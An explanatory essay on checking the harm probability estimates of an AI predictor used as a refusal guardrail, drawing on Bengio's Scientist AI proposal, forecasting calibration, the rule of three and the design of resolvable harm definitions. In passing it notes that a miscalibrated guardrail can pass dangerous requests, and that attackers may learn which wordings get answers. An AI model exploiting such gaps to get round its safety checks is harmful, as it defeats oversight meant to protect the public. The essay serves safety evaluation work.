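# Checking an AI predictor's probability estimates for rare catastrophic harms

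## Harm estimates, refusals and calibration

In AI safety, a guardrail checks an AI system's output before it can affect anything outside the system. Some researchers propose a guardrail in which an AI predictor estimates the probability that answering a request, or allowing an action, will lead to a specified harm, and the system refuses when the estimate is too high. The predictor is hard to test because the harms that most concern these researchers, such as an attack that kills thousands of people, almost never happen. There is no record of catastrophes to compare its estimates with, the way a weather service can compare its forecasts with a year of rain.

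### The Scientist AI proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have developed the idea in the most detail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a non-agentic system, meaning that it pursues no goals in the world and only answers questions with probabilities. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data. Its inference machine then averages the predictions of those theories, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. The averaging is meant for safety. If two theories explain the evidence equally well but only one predicts harm, the system should give a probability in between, because confidence in either theory would be arbitrary.

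As a guardrail, the Scientist AI first lists the plausible readings of a safety rule written in ordinary language. It then estimates the probability that a proposed action or answer violates at least one of those readings, and blocks it if the probability exceeds a preset threshold. Bengio and colleagues want this mainly as a check on powerful AI agents, but they also apply it to the Scientist AI's own answers, because a user could use its knowledge to build a weapon. A second instance of the system assesses the risk of the question or the answer, and the system withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

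In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes current safety tests as spot checks, which try a system on selected cases to learn about its general risk. The guardrail instead evaluates each query or answer as it comes.

The newest version of the design uses a slightly different rule. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it abstains. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by a set amount or more. This rule counts only the risk the answer adds, and it depends on the background risk. Suppose an answer adds one in a million to the probability of harm. If that probability would otherwise have been 1 in 100, the log-odds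 rise by about 0.0001; if it would have been 1 in 10,000, they rise by about 0.01, a hundred times as much. A plain cut-off on the probability, as in the 2025 proposal, is easier to follow, and the problem of checking the estimate is much the same for both.

Either rule depends on the accuracy of the predictor's estimates. If the predictor assigns a dangerous request a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, the request will pass under almost any threshold. If it assigns harmless requests a one-in-a-hundred chance, the guardrail will block useful work. Changing the threshold cannot correct both errors in the same predictor.

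The theory behind the design does not establish that the predictor's harm estimates are accurate. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, and argue, without a full proof, that the bound is small. Their argument concerns harms that would require the predictor to understate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. They set aside human misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also leave open whether the ideal estimate, which training is meant to approximate, would account for the relevant hazards. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), by LawZero, the nonprofit that develops the design, also lists deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes among the things that the safety case does not cover by itself. If the predictor misjudges a single malicious request, both exclusions apply.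 Scientist AI is also still in development, so there is no finished system to test. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to continue the work.

### A service that refuses

A hypothetical company runs a service that answers 10 million scientific requests a year. Before each answer goes out, a predictor estimates the probability that the answer will contribute to an attack killing at least 1,000 people. If the estimate exceeds one in a million, the service refuses the request.

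The *harm predicate* is the exact description of the event whose probability the predictor estimates, in this case "the answer to this request contributes to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people". It is either true or false. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which derives a cautious upper bound on the probability of harm, also treats harm as a yes-or-no event and leaves open what that event is. In the 2026 design, the designers choose the event. Bengio and colleagues call this choice a very difficult normative question and do not resolve it.

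The *harm estimate* is the predictor's probability that the harm predicate will come true if the service answers. The service refuses when this estimate is above the *refusal threshold*, here one in a million.

To *resolve* a question is to settle, by stated rules, whether the event happened. Someone can resolve "Will it rain at the airport tomorrow?" the next night by reading the rain gauge. The service's harm predicate is harder to resolve because it has no deadline, no standard for what counts as contributing, and no designated judge.

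A threshold on single requests also does not usefully limit the total risk. If each of the 10 million requests had a probability just under one in a million of contributing to such an attack, the service would answer them all, and on average close to ten answers a year would contribute to one. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a limit on each release from a limit on the whole deployment, and note that meeting the first does not guarantee meeting the second. Most real requests would presumably fall far below the threshold, but someone has to check that assumption about the harm estimates.

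### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Checking this takes a long run of forecasts, because one day's weather cannot show that a forecast of 30% was wrong. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2018) compares forecasts only with outcomes, so nobody has to know the "true" probability of rain on a given day, or even believe that there is one.

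To check a rain forecaster's calibration, we group the forecasts by stated probability and count how often it rained in each group. Here are 400 invented days of forecasts from one forecaster.

| Stated chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days it rained | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 37 | 93% |
| 60% | 60 | 35 | 58% |
| 30% | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| 10% | 150 | 14 | 9% |
| 1% | 50 | 0 | 0% |

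The first and last columns stay close together, so the forecaster looks well calibrated. The forecasts also add up to 117.5 expected wet days, and it rained on 117. Dawid calls this agreement between totals "overall calibration" and treats it as a minimal sanity check. Agreement within each row is a stricter test.

A second forecaster knows only that it rains there on about 29% of days, so she announces 29% every evening. That figure is the *base rate*, or how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Her table has a single row showing 400 days at 29%, with rain on 117 of them, which is 29%. Her calibration is excellent, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. By contrast, the first forecaster gave 60% or more on 100 days, and it rained on 72 of those.

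The second forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event follows than to the cases where it does not. For a harm predictor, that means higher estimates for the requests that turn out harmful. (Some of the forecasting literature calls this "resolution", which has nothing to do with settling a question.)

Dawid gives a more extreme pair of forecasters. It rains every second day. One forecaster always announces 50%, while the other announces 100% or 0% and is always right. Both pass the row-by-row check. To tell them apart, we have to check a subset of days chosen without regard to the weather, such as the odd-numbered days. If those are the wet days, the first forecaster's average forecast is still 50%, but it rains on all of them.

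A base-rate forecaster's failure is more serious in a guardrail than in a weather forecast. Suppose that over ten years and 100 million requests, exactly one answer contributes to an attack. A predictor that gives every request a probability of one in 100 million is then perfectly calibrated. But all its estimates are below the refusal threshold, so the service answers every request, including the one the guardrail was meant to stop. If the base rate were above the threshold, the service would refuse every request.

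Discrimination without calibration also fails, though less obviously. A predictor might rank all 10 million requests correctly by danger and still give each an estimate a thousand times too small. A request that should get one in ten thousand would get one in ten million, and pass. A fixed threshold works only if both the order and the size of the estimates are right, at least near the threshold.

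### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A score rates each forecast against what happened, and its average over many forecasts reflects both qualities at once. Let p be the stated probability, and let e be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two usual scores are

- Brier score: (p − e)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln(p) if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it did not

In this form, lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If it rains after a 30% forecast of rain, the Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the logarithmic score is −ln(0.3), about 1.20. If it stays dry, they are 0.3² = 0.09 and −ln(0.7), about 0.36.

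Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. For the Brier score, a forecaster who believes that the probability is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q, so stating any other probability gives a higher, and therefore worse, expected score.

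Over the 400 days above, the first forecaster averages about 0.13 on the Brier score and 0.40 on the logarithmic score, while the base-rate forecaster averages 0.21 and 0.60. Both scores show a difference between the forecasters that her one-row table does not.

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes very differently. Suppose an event happens after a forecast of one in a thousand. The Brier score is 0.998, and a forecast of one in a million would have raised it only to 0.999998. The same change would have doubled the logarithmic score from 6.9 to 13.8, and that score has no upper limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

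### The bottom row

The last row of the rain table provides the weakest evidence. Fifty dry days are unsurprising if the chance of rain on such days is 1%, and even less surprising if it is 1 in 10,000, so the row can't distinguish the two. This scarcely matters to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because that decision depends on the rows above, which contain plenty of wet days.

The service makes its decision in the bottom row, where it refuses a request at two in a million and answers one at half in a million. There are almost no observed events to show which of those estimates was more accurate. Even 100,000 requests, each with a true probability of exactly one in a million, would produce only 0.1 events on average. Scoring the estimates doesn't solve this problem. If no attack follows, an estimate of one in a million gets a Brier score of one trillionth, and an estimate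 of one in a billion gets a lower, and therefore better, score. Over a period without attacks, the predictor that gives the lowest estimates therefore scores slightly better. Refusals reduce the evidence further, because nobody finds out what answering a refused request would have led to.

Testing the predictor therefore starts with working out how many cases a direct count would need. The tester then writes a harm predicate specific enough for an outsider to settle whether the harm happened, and chooses how broad the event should be. Next, the tester looks for proxy events that are more frequent or come earlier than the catastrophe and seem to carry information about it, and estimates how often the catastrophe would follow from them. Records of smaller harms may also support some inference about larger ones. The tester can score the predictor on the questions that resolve, and can add checks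 that don't require waiting for any harm, such as whether its answers to related questions are consistent. The operator then has to choose a rule for refusing requests using estimates that are only partly checked, and judge how much the checks could have established.

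## How many cases a direct check would need

The most direct way to test a low harm estimate is to answer many requests that received that estimate and count the attacks that follow. With probabilities near one in a million, the count will probably be zero, so the tester has to work out how much evidence a count of zero provides.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each of n independent cases has the same probability p of causing harm. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a harmless record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

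- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if no event occurs in n independent cases, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on its probability. Supporting a claim that the risk is at most one in a million therefore requires about 3 million harmless cases.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations without a death. Such a record can be weaker evidence than it sounds. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give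 a new one to 167 patients and see no reactions. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the record doesn't show that the new agent is as safe as the old one.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the rate itself to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. That distance grows as the cars get safer, because deaths become rarer.

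By the same formula, estimating the average risk to within 20% would require observing about 96 attacks if the requests that the hypothetical service answers carry an average risk of one in 100 million. Observing that many would take about 9.6 billion requests, or 960 years of operation.

To check the estimates close to the refusal threshold, the tester needs the 3 million harmless cases to be requests with estimates in that range. If the service receives 1,000 of those a year, collecting them will take 3,000 years. The service handles 10 million requests a year in total, so one year without an attack would put the upper bound on the average risk at 3 in 10 million, which is below the threshold. But that average covers every answered request, and most of them are presumably nowhere near dangerous, so it doesn't show whether the estimates close to the threshold are accurate.

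### Quiet years at the service

Say the harm estimates for the answered requests average one in 100 million. If they are right, we should expect 0.1 attacks a year. If the true average is ten times higher, we should expect one a year.

A *quiet period* is a stretch of time, or a run of cases, in which the harm did not occur. If attacks arise independently, the probability of a quiet period is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of attacks in it. If attacks average one a year, the probability of three quiet years in a row is e^(−3), or about 5%, as in the rule of three, applied here to time.

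| True average risk | Expected attacks a year | Chance of three quiet years | Quiet years before the chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 74% | 30 |
| 1 in 50 million | 0.2 | 55% | 15 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 5% | 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | practically zero | 0.3 |

If the estimates were a hundred times too low across the whole service, an attack would probably follow within months, but a twofold underestimate could go unnoticed for many years.

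These figures assume that investigators would trace an attack to the service, and that the attack would come soon after the service's answer. When a medical study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If an attacker needs two years to prepare, the service's answers from the last two years have not yet had time to do harm, so three years without a known attack supply about one year of evidence.

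A more serious limitation is that a quiet period, even with every attack counted, can't show that the predictor found the dangerous requests. The total would look the same if it had missed them. Suppose 100 of the year's answered requests each carry a true risk of one in 1,000, and the rest carry none. The expected number of attacks is again 0.1 a year, and the chance of a quiet year is still about 90%, even though the predictor has passed 100 requests whose risk is a thousand times the refusal threshold.

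Dawid separates theories that treat probability as an attribute of groups from those that treat it as an attribute of individuals. Counting attacks gives a figure for a group, but the service has to decide about individual requests. Drug safety has a similar problem. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that an average effect can hide important differences between patients, and advise researchers to check whether a drug's risks vary between subgroups. A tester could examine subgroups of requests too, but would first have to know which requests are dangerous, which is what the predictor is supposed to find out. Even with a perfect list of the 100 dangerous requests each year, the tester would need 3,000 of them to pass without harm, which would take 30 years, to put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on their risk.

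### Comparing two claims

The tester can compare two claims about a risk using the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observed record if one claim is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

A study of biological threats includes two annual risks, 0.3% and 1.5%. The probability of a year without an event is 0.997 at the lower risk and 0.985 at the higher one, so each such year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20 ÷ ln(0.997/0.985), or about 247 years without an event. Even if 0.3% is correct, the chance of going that long without an event is only 48%.

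Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that ordinary forecasts also take many questions to check, as when distinguishing a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If 70% is right, it typically takes about 140 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor. To distinguish a risk of half in a million from one of two in a million at the same odds, the tester would typically need about 3.7 million requests, all with the same true risk.

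The likelihood ratio multiplies the tester's prior odds, so people who start with different odds can still disagree widely after seeing the same record without a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied this problem for software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a period without failures, should give even odds that the software will run for at least that long again before failing. To become confident of a median time to failure of a billion hours, that observer would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failing. If the goal is a million hours and the test can last only a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe that the software meets the goal before the test begins.

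Winkler and colleagues show how much the starting belief matters in the contrast-agent example. Starting beliefs that statisticians use as neutral give upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%, while one based on the old agent's record gives 0.11%. For the service, one tester might start with a belief equivalent to having seen 0.1 attacks in 10 million requests, and another with the equivalent of one attack in 10 million. After a year without attacks, both halve their estimates, to one in 200 million and one in 20 million, so they still disagree by a factor of ten.

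A tester who uses the upper bound in every later calculation, to be cautious and avoid the argument, can end up underestimating a risk. The daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first newborn to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder came to 5.3% with their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, but only 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound, because a higher false-alarm rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness.

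The 2026 guardrail design has the same weakness. A deliberately high figure for the background risk makes an answer's effect on the log-odds look smaller, so more answers would pass.

### Scores at very low probabilities

At very low probabilities, the choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters a great deal. Suppose a request has a true risk q of one in 1,000 and the predictor's estimate p is one in a million. The expected extra penalties for the wrong estimate are

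- Brier: (p − q)², about 0.000001
- Logarithmic: q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), about 0.0059

If the truth and the estimate are swapped, the predictor gives one in 1,000 to a request whose true risk is one in a million. The Brier penalty doesn't change, but the logarithmic penalty drops to about 0.001.

The logarithmic score penalizes a thousandfold underestimate about six times as heavily as a thousandfold overestimate. That suits a guardrail, where an underestimate may let a dangerous request through. Either error changes the Brier score only in the sixth decimal place, so ordinary forecasting errors on other questions would hide it. The tester should therefore use the logarithmic score for very low estimates and report it separately from the scores on everyday questions, where the Brier score works well.

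The disadvantage is that nearly all of the logarithmic penalty comes from the rare event. Suppose the predictor gave each of the 100 dangerous requests a probability of one in a million. In a year with no attack, its total logarithmic score would be about 0.1 better than that of a predictor that gave the true risks. In a year with one attack, it would be about 6.8 worse. The predictor that gave the true risks would have the better average score over many years, but the worse score in about nine years out of ten.

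A single mistake in resolving a question can also dominate the score. When an expert checked 100 questions that Bosse and colleagues had resolved automatically, one "yes" should have been a "no". A false "yes" adds 13.8 to the total of a predictor that gave the event a probability of one in a million. Since the score has no upper limit, the tester should set a minimum permitted estimate in advance.

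### Cases that share a cause

The arithmetic so far assumes that requests are independent, but someone planning an attack may send 50 of them. All 50 answers turn out harmless if the plan fails, and all 50 may have contributed to the attack if it succeeds.

In the extreme case where all 10 million requests come in groups of 50 like this, a quiet year supplies only 200,000 independent cases. The upper bound on the risk of a request then rises from 0.3 in a million to 15 in a million, well above the refusal threshold.

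For weaker dependence, a common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. The correlation is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they always agree. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the 10 million requests are equivalent to about 1.7 million independent ones. This *effective sample size* is only a rough guide here, because the tester cannot measure ρ from a record without any attacks.

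Weather records contain the same kind of repetition. Hess (2025), in *Radar Maxima*, counts heavy rain within 40 km of each of 399 German weather stations. These circles contain about five stations on average, so a single storm can appear in the record several times.

Requests from people who have never met can also become more dangerous for the same reason. If a powerful design tool leaks, this may happen to many requests in the same week. Suppose such a leak happens in one year out of twenty, with two attacks expected in that year and no risk in the others. The long-run average is still 0.1 attacks a year. If attacks arose independently at that rate, the chance of thirty years without an attack would be 5%. With the risk concentrated in leak years, the chance is 27%, so thirty years without an attack would be much weaker evidence against a rate of 0.1.

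Predictors can also share mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which several teams wrote separate versions of a program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Combining the versions improved reliability, but much less than if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder for everyone. A second predictor that also rates a dangerous request as safe may therefore add little evidence that the request is safe.

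### After a single attack

If an attack occurs and investigators trace it to a request that the predictor had rated at one in 10 million, that doesn't prove the estimate was wrong. According to Hess, an event that follows a low forecast makes it less likely that the forecasting system is good, but doesn't necessarily mean that the system is poor. Dawid describes the statistician Ronald Fisher's reasoning that after a surprising result, either the hypothesis is false or something rare has happened. With 10 million requests a year, a rare event has many chances to happen.

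If the service's true rate is 0.1 attacks a year, there is a 26% chance of at least one attack in three years. Exactly one attack in the first year is about four times as probable at a rate of one a year as at a rate of 0.1. But exactly one attack in three years is less probable at the higher rate (15% against 22%), because there would probably have been more than one attack at that rate.

An attack would be much stronger evidence if it came from the requests that the predictor had rated safest. If the predictor rates 9 million requests a year at one in 10 billion each, the expected number of attacks from them over three years is 0.0027. Even one attack from this group would suggest that the predictor badly underestimates some of the risks in it, provided that the tester had defined the group before the attack. The attack still wouldn't show which of the other estimates were wrong.

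An event in a given year is five times as probable if the annual risk is 1.5% as it is if the risk is 0.3%. One event would offset the evidence for the lower figure from about 133 years without one. But a tester who started with even odds and observed only the year of the event would still give the lower figure a one-in-six chance.

### Old data in a changing world

Waiting 247 years to test one predictor is impossible, and the record would lose relevance long before then. Littlewood and Strigini warn that past performance supports a prediction only if future use resembles past use. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and much less reliable at another. The company may retrain the predictor, new users will join the service, and attackers may learn which wordings get an answer.

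Weather forecasters accept some of this mismatch to get enough data. A given German station gets more than 40 mm of rain in an hour only about once in 30 years, so Hess uses forecasts going back to December 2010, from three successive forecasting systems. But an attacker, unlike rain, can respond to a forecast.

The tester can allow for change by giving older cases less weight. If each year's requests get 70% of the weight of the following year's, the weighted total will never exceed about 33 million, however long the service runs, so the rule-of-three bound will never fall below about one in 11 million. A record with no catastrophes could then never support a claim of one in 100 million by itself.

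Simulation can make testing faster, but it adds new sources of doubt. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence was now limited by how far the simulation and the method for judging its results could be trusted. They also rejected a single numerical limit for all systems, since the available evidence differs from system to system. The company could easily generate 3 million test requests, but to count attacks it would have to simulate what people do with the answers, and somebody would have to check that simulation.

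The basic calculation is useful even though its assumptions are generous. In the 2025 mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor argues for checking a safety claim under the best possible conditions, where nothing changes and all the evidence is relevant, because this shows how overoptimistic the claim is. Suppose the company announced, after two years with no detected attacks, that its answers carried an average risk of one in 100 million. The record would support an upper bound of only about one in 7 million, even if every request were independent and every attack were detected.

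## Writing a harm event that can be judged to have happened or not

To count attacks, someone has to be able to tell whether an attack happened and whether an answer from the service contributed to it. Suppose the company first describes the harm as "the answer helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack". Two careful people could study the same attack and disagree about whether this had happened, because the description doesn't define "mass-casualty" by a number of deaths or specify what counts as help. The tester needs a harm predicate that both people would resolve the same way.

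### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check the description of an event with the *clairvoyance test*. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future. The description passes if the clairvoyant could say whether the event happened without asking what the description means.

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, name the clairvoyant test after the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) credits the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who described it in 1988. The test is at least ten years older than that, since *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) recommends it to analysts who interview experts about uncertain quantities. The manual's example of a badly defined quantity is "the price of wheat in 1980", because the clairvoyant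 would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. The manual replaces it with the closing price of 10,000 bushels on June 30, 1980, at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. Even this version leaves out the kind of wheat, which shows how easy it is to miss a detail.

*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* applies the test to "it will rain at Stanford next Monday". It sharpens the event to say that most of the people at the Stanford coffee house at 9pm that day, if they are willing to vote, will say it rained somewhere on campus between sunrise and sunset. Holding the vote settles whether that event happened. But the event is now what people say about the rain, and they could be wrong. A harm predicate has the same problem if it depends on someone's findings about an attack.

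The clairvoyant also answers only unambiguous questions of fact and volunteers no other information. In *Decision Flexibility* (2013), he can tell a gambler how the next coin will land, but he won't mention that the gambler's opponent is about to have a heart attack over the result unless asked. A precise definition of the event can likewise leave out a harm that its writer never thought of, which is part of the problem of deciding how broad to make the event.

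Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because a human resolver doesn't know every fact and has to work from records. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training AI forecasters, therefore gives its forecasters resolution criteria that state the exact event, the source that measures it and the date on which the question is resolved.

### First draft: event, severity, place and period

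The first draft replaces "mass-casualty" with a number and sets limits in space and time:

> Within five years of the answer's release, one or more people deliberately carry out an attack that kills at least 1,000 people within 90 days, anywhere in the world, and the answer contributes to the attack.

The word "deliberately" excludes accidents, and the 90-day limit excludes people who die of their injuries a year later. The five years start at the time stamp in the company's log, in Coordinated Universal Time, so it is clear whether an attack on the last evening falls within the period.

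The length of the period is a compromise. A one-year limit would give the tester results sooner but would miss any attacker who needed two years to prepare. If the limit were twenty years, the predictor would be obsolete before anyone could finish checking it.

When a word is hard to define, a writer can sometimes use a specific indicator instead. In their instructions to question-writing AI agents, Bosse and colleagues suggest replacing "go to war" with "more than 10 missiles" fired within 24 hours. "Missile" still needs a definition, but it is easier to define than "war". For the service, the death count is such an indicator, but it leaves out an attack that injures 20,000 people and kills 400, which the company may also want to prevent.

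The clairvoyant would still have to ask one question about this draft, which is what "contributes" means.

### Second draft: who could establish that an answer contributed

"The answer contributed" could be any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Useful records | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker received the answer | Request logs, account details, the attacker's devices | The company and investigators |
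| The attacker used it in preparing the attack | Notes, messages, testimony | Police and courts |
| Without it, the attack would have failed or killed fewer people | No direct record; experts compare the plan with what the attacker could have learned elsewhere | Nobody |

Whether the attacker received an answer is easiest to establish, but this would count an attacker who only asked the service about something unrelated to the attack, such as how to fix a bicycle. The third claim, that the answer made a difference, is closest to what the company cares about, since an answer that made no difference did no harm. But it depends on what would have happened without the answer. Even a clairvoyant who knew every past, present and future event might be unable to settle that, so a panel of experts can't do so reliably.

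The second draft therefore uses the middle claim, even though it counts an answer that merely repeated a textbook the attacker already had. The panel can record its opinion about whether the answer made a difference, as long as that opinion doesn't change the resolution.

> … and, within three years of the attack, a panel independent of the company, using the company's logs and the investigators' evidence, finds it more likely than not that an attacker received the answer and used it to prepare the attack.

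A panel that the company appoints and funds before the test begins will at least exist when the tester needs it. A court verdict is a more familiar source, but there may be no trial if the attacker dies in the attack, and an acquittal wouldn't settle the question because a criminal court requires stronger proof than "more likely than not". A public inquiry might never take place. Bosse and colleagues told their agents to avoid questions that depend on a one-off report somebody may not publish.

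*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, uses a similar body, a "resolution council" that gives its best estimate where no source exists. But for a question about how much extinction risk a training run would create, a council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters", according to the list, so its answer would be one more forecast. The service's panel is useful only if it sees evidence that the predictor didn't have, especially the logs and the attacker's papers.

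People also tend to replace a narrow question about evidence with a larger one about blame. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a question about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive element, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read it as "Did Israel kill Arafat?", were sure that it hadn't, and answered no. The teams did find evidence of polonium, but this didn't establish how it had got there. After an attack, people could make the reverse mistake by treating the presence of the service's answer on a suspect's laptop as proof that the suspect used it.

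The Arafat investigation took place many years after his death, and a finding about the service could also come late. If an attack came near the end of the five years and took three years to investigate, the question would be settled about eight years after the predictor answered it. The company must keep its logs until then. If it deletes them after 90 days to protect its users' privacy, the panel will usually have to depend on what the attacker kept. A sealed archive that only the panel can open would reduce the conflict with privacy, though it would be a tempting target for thieves.

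The panel will miss some contributions, so the estimate for the written predicate should be lower than the probability of the harm. Suppose the panel would trace half of the attacks that an answer contributed to. A well-calibrated predictor would then give the written predicate half the probability of the harm, and the company would have to refuse requests at one in two million to get the protection it intended at one in a million. This correction works only if the chance of tracing is about the same for every request. Careful attackers leave fewer records, so their requests would need a larger correction.

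### Third draft: silence, borderline cases and annulment

The second draft has no rule for cases where the panel finds no evidence of the event. Bosse and colleagues observe that the absence of reports is good evidence that a very prominent event didn't happen. If the United States attacked Greenland, for example, we would hear about it. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence when the event is obscure and administrative. The service's predicate has one element of each kind, since news organizations would report an attack that killed 1,000 people, but an answer's part in it could easily go unnoticed.

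*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes forecasting questions, instructs an AI resolver to declare a question unresolvable if the evidence is indirect, if sources conflict, or if it can't establish when the event first occurred. This is reasonable for building a clean set of questions from news articles, but in a test of harm estimates it would discard most of the cases that matter, because nearly all evidence about how an attacker used an answer is indirect. Almost all the remaining cases would be harmless, so a predictor that had missed the dangerous requests would still score well.

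The third draft keeps the wording of the second and adds rules for these situations:

- If no attack meets the threshold in the five years, the question resolves "no".
- If an attack does, and the panel examines the evidence without finding that an attacker probably used the answer, the question also resolves "no".
- If official death counts differ a year after the attack, the panel takes their median.
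- Attacks that the same people carry out under one plan count as one attack. Acts of a state's armed forces in a war don't count.
- An answer counts even if the attacker got it from another user.
- The panel annuls the question if the service refused the request, because there was then no answer to contribute to anything.
- After an attack, the panel annuls the questions about any answers that it can't rule out because records are missing.

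If the official counts are 950 and 1,100, for instance, the median is 1,025 and the attack qualifies. A different rule would be equally defensible, but the company has to choose one before it knows the counts. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once forecasting has opened, because the changes could affect forecasts that people have already made.

Under the last rule, annulments for missing records can occur only after a real attack, so they could remove the predictor's worst failures from the test. The tester should publish the number of these annulments next to the score, along with the attack that led to them.

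### Six published failure modes

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists six ways a question can fail to capture what its writer wanted to know. The description of a harm event could fail in the same ways.

| Failure mode | Harm example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Helps" could mean supplying a plan or translating a letter |
| Underspecification | Official death counts fall on both sides of 1,000, and no rule says which to use |
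| Spurious resolution | A careless engineer who uses the service causes an explosion that kills 1,200, and the predicate doesn't require intent |
| Trivial pathway | The predicate includes deaths in war, so the estimate for a routine engineering request depends mostly on whether a war breaks out |
| Badly tuned parameter | The severity threshold is 100 million deaths in a day, so all the estimates are practically zero |
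| Bad incentives | The company ends the test if an attack happens, so nobody scores the predictor on it |

A spurious resolution occurs when an event fits a question's wording but isn't the kind of event the question was meant to cover. The guide adapts its example from a question used by the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's research team in a forecasting tournament, about whether an incident would cause loss of life in the South China Sea. The question's writers were interested in conflict over a contested sea, but the answer would also have been "yes" if a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat.

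The guide's example of bad incentives is a question about whether the world will end in a given year. A forecaster does best by stating the lowest probability allowed, whatever she believes, because nobody will be around to penalize her if she is wrong. An attack that kills 1,000 people might create a similar problem by putting the company out of business before the forecasts are scored. The tester can avoid this by arranging in advance for someone else to hold the forecasts and finish the scoring.

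Metaculus is also concerned that forecasters could profit by making an event happen, so its rules discourage questions about harmful acts, with exceptions for cases of wide public interest. A public betting market on the service's harm predicates would therefore be a poor idea, even if it attracted good forecasters.

The severity threshold of a harm predicate depends on what the company wants to prevent, so the advice on parameters doesn't apply well here. Question writers usually choose the value that makes the answer most uncertain. Bosse and colleagues, for example, asked their agents for questions with a probability between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%. A tester who needs more uncertain questions has to write them about other events.

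### Who resolves, and who can appeal

On Metaculus, the person who writes a question can't resolve it. Only the site's administrators can, and they normally reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle. The service's panel will need far longer after an attack, but separating these roles matters even more for the service because a "yes" could expose the company to lawsuits. The company therefore shouldn't choose the answer or be able to dismiss the panel.

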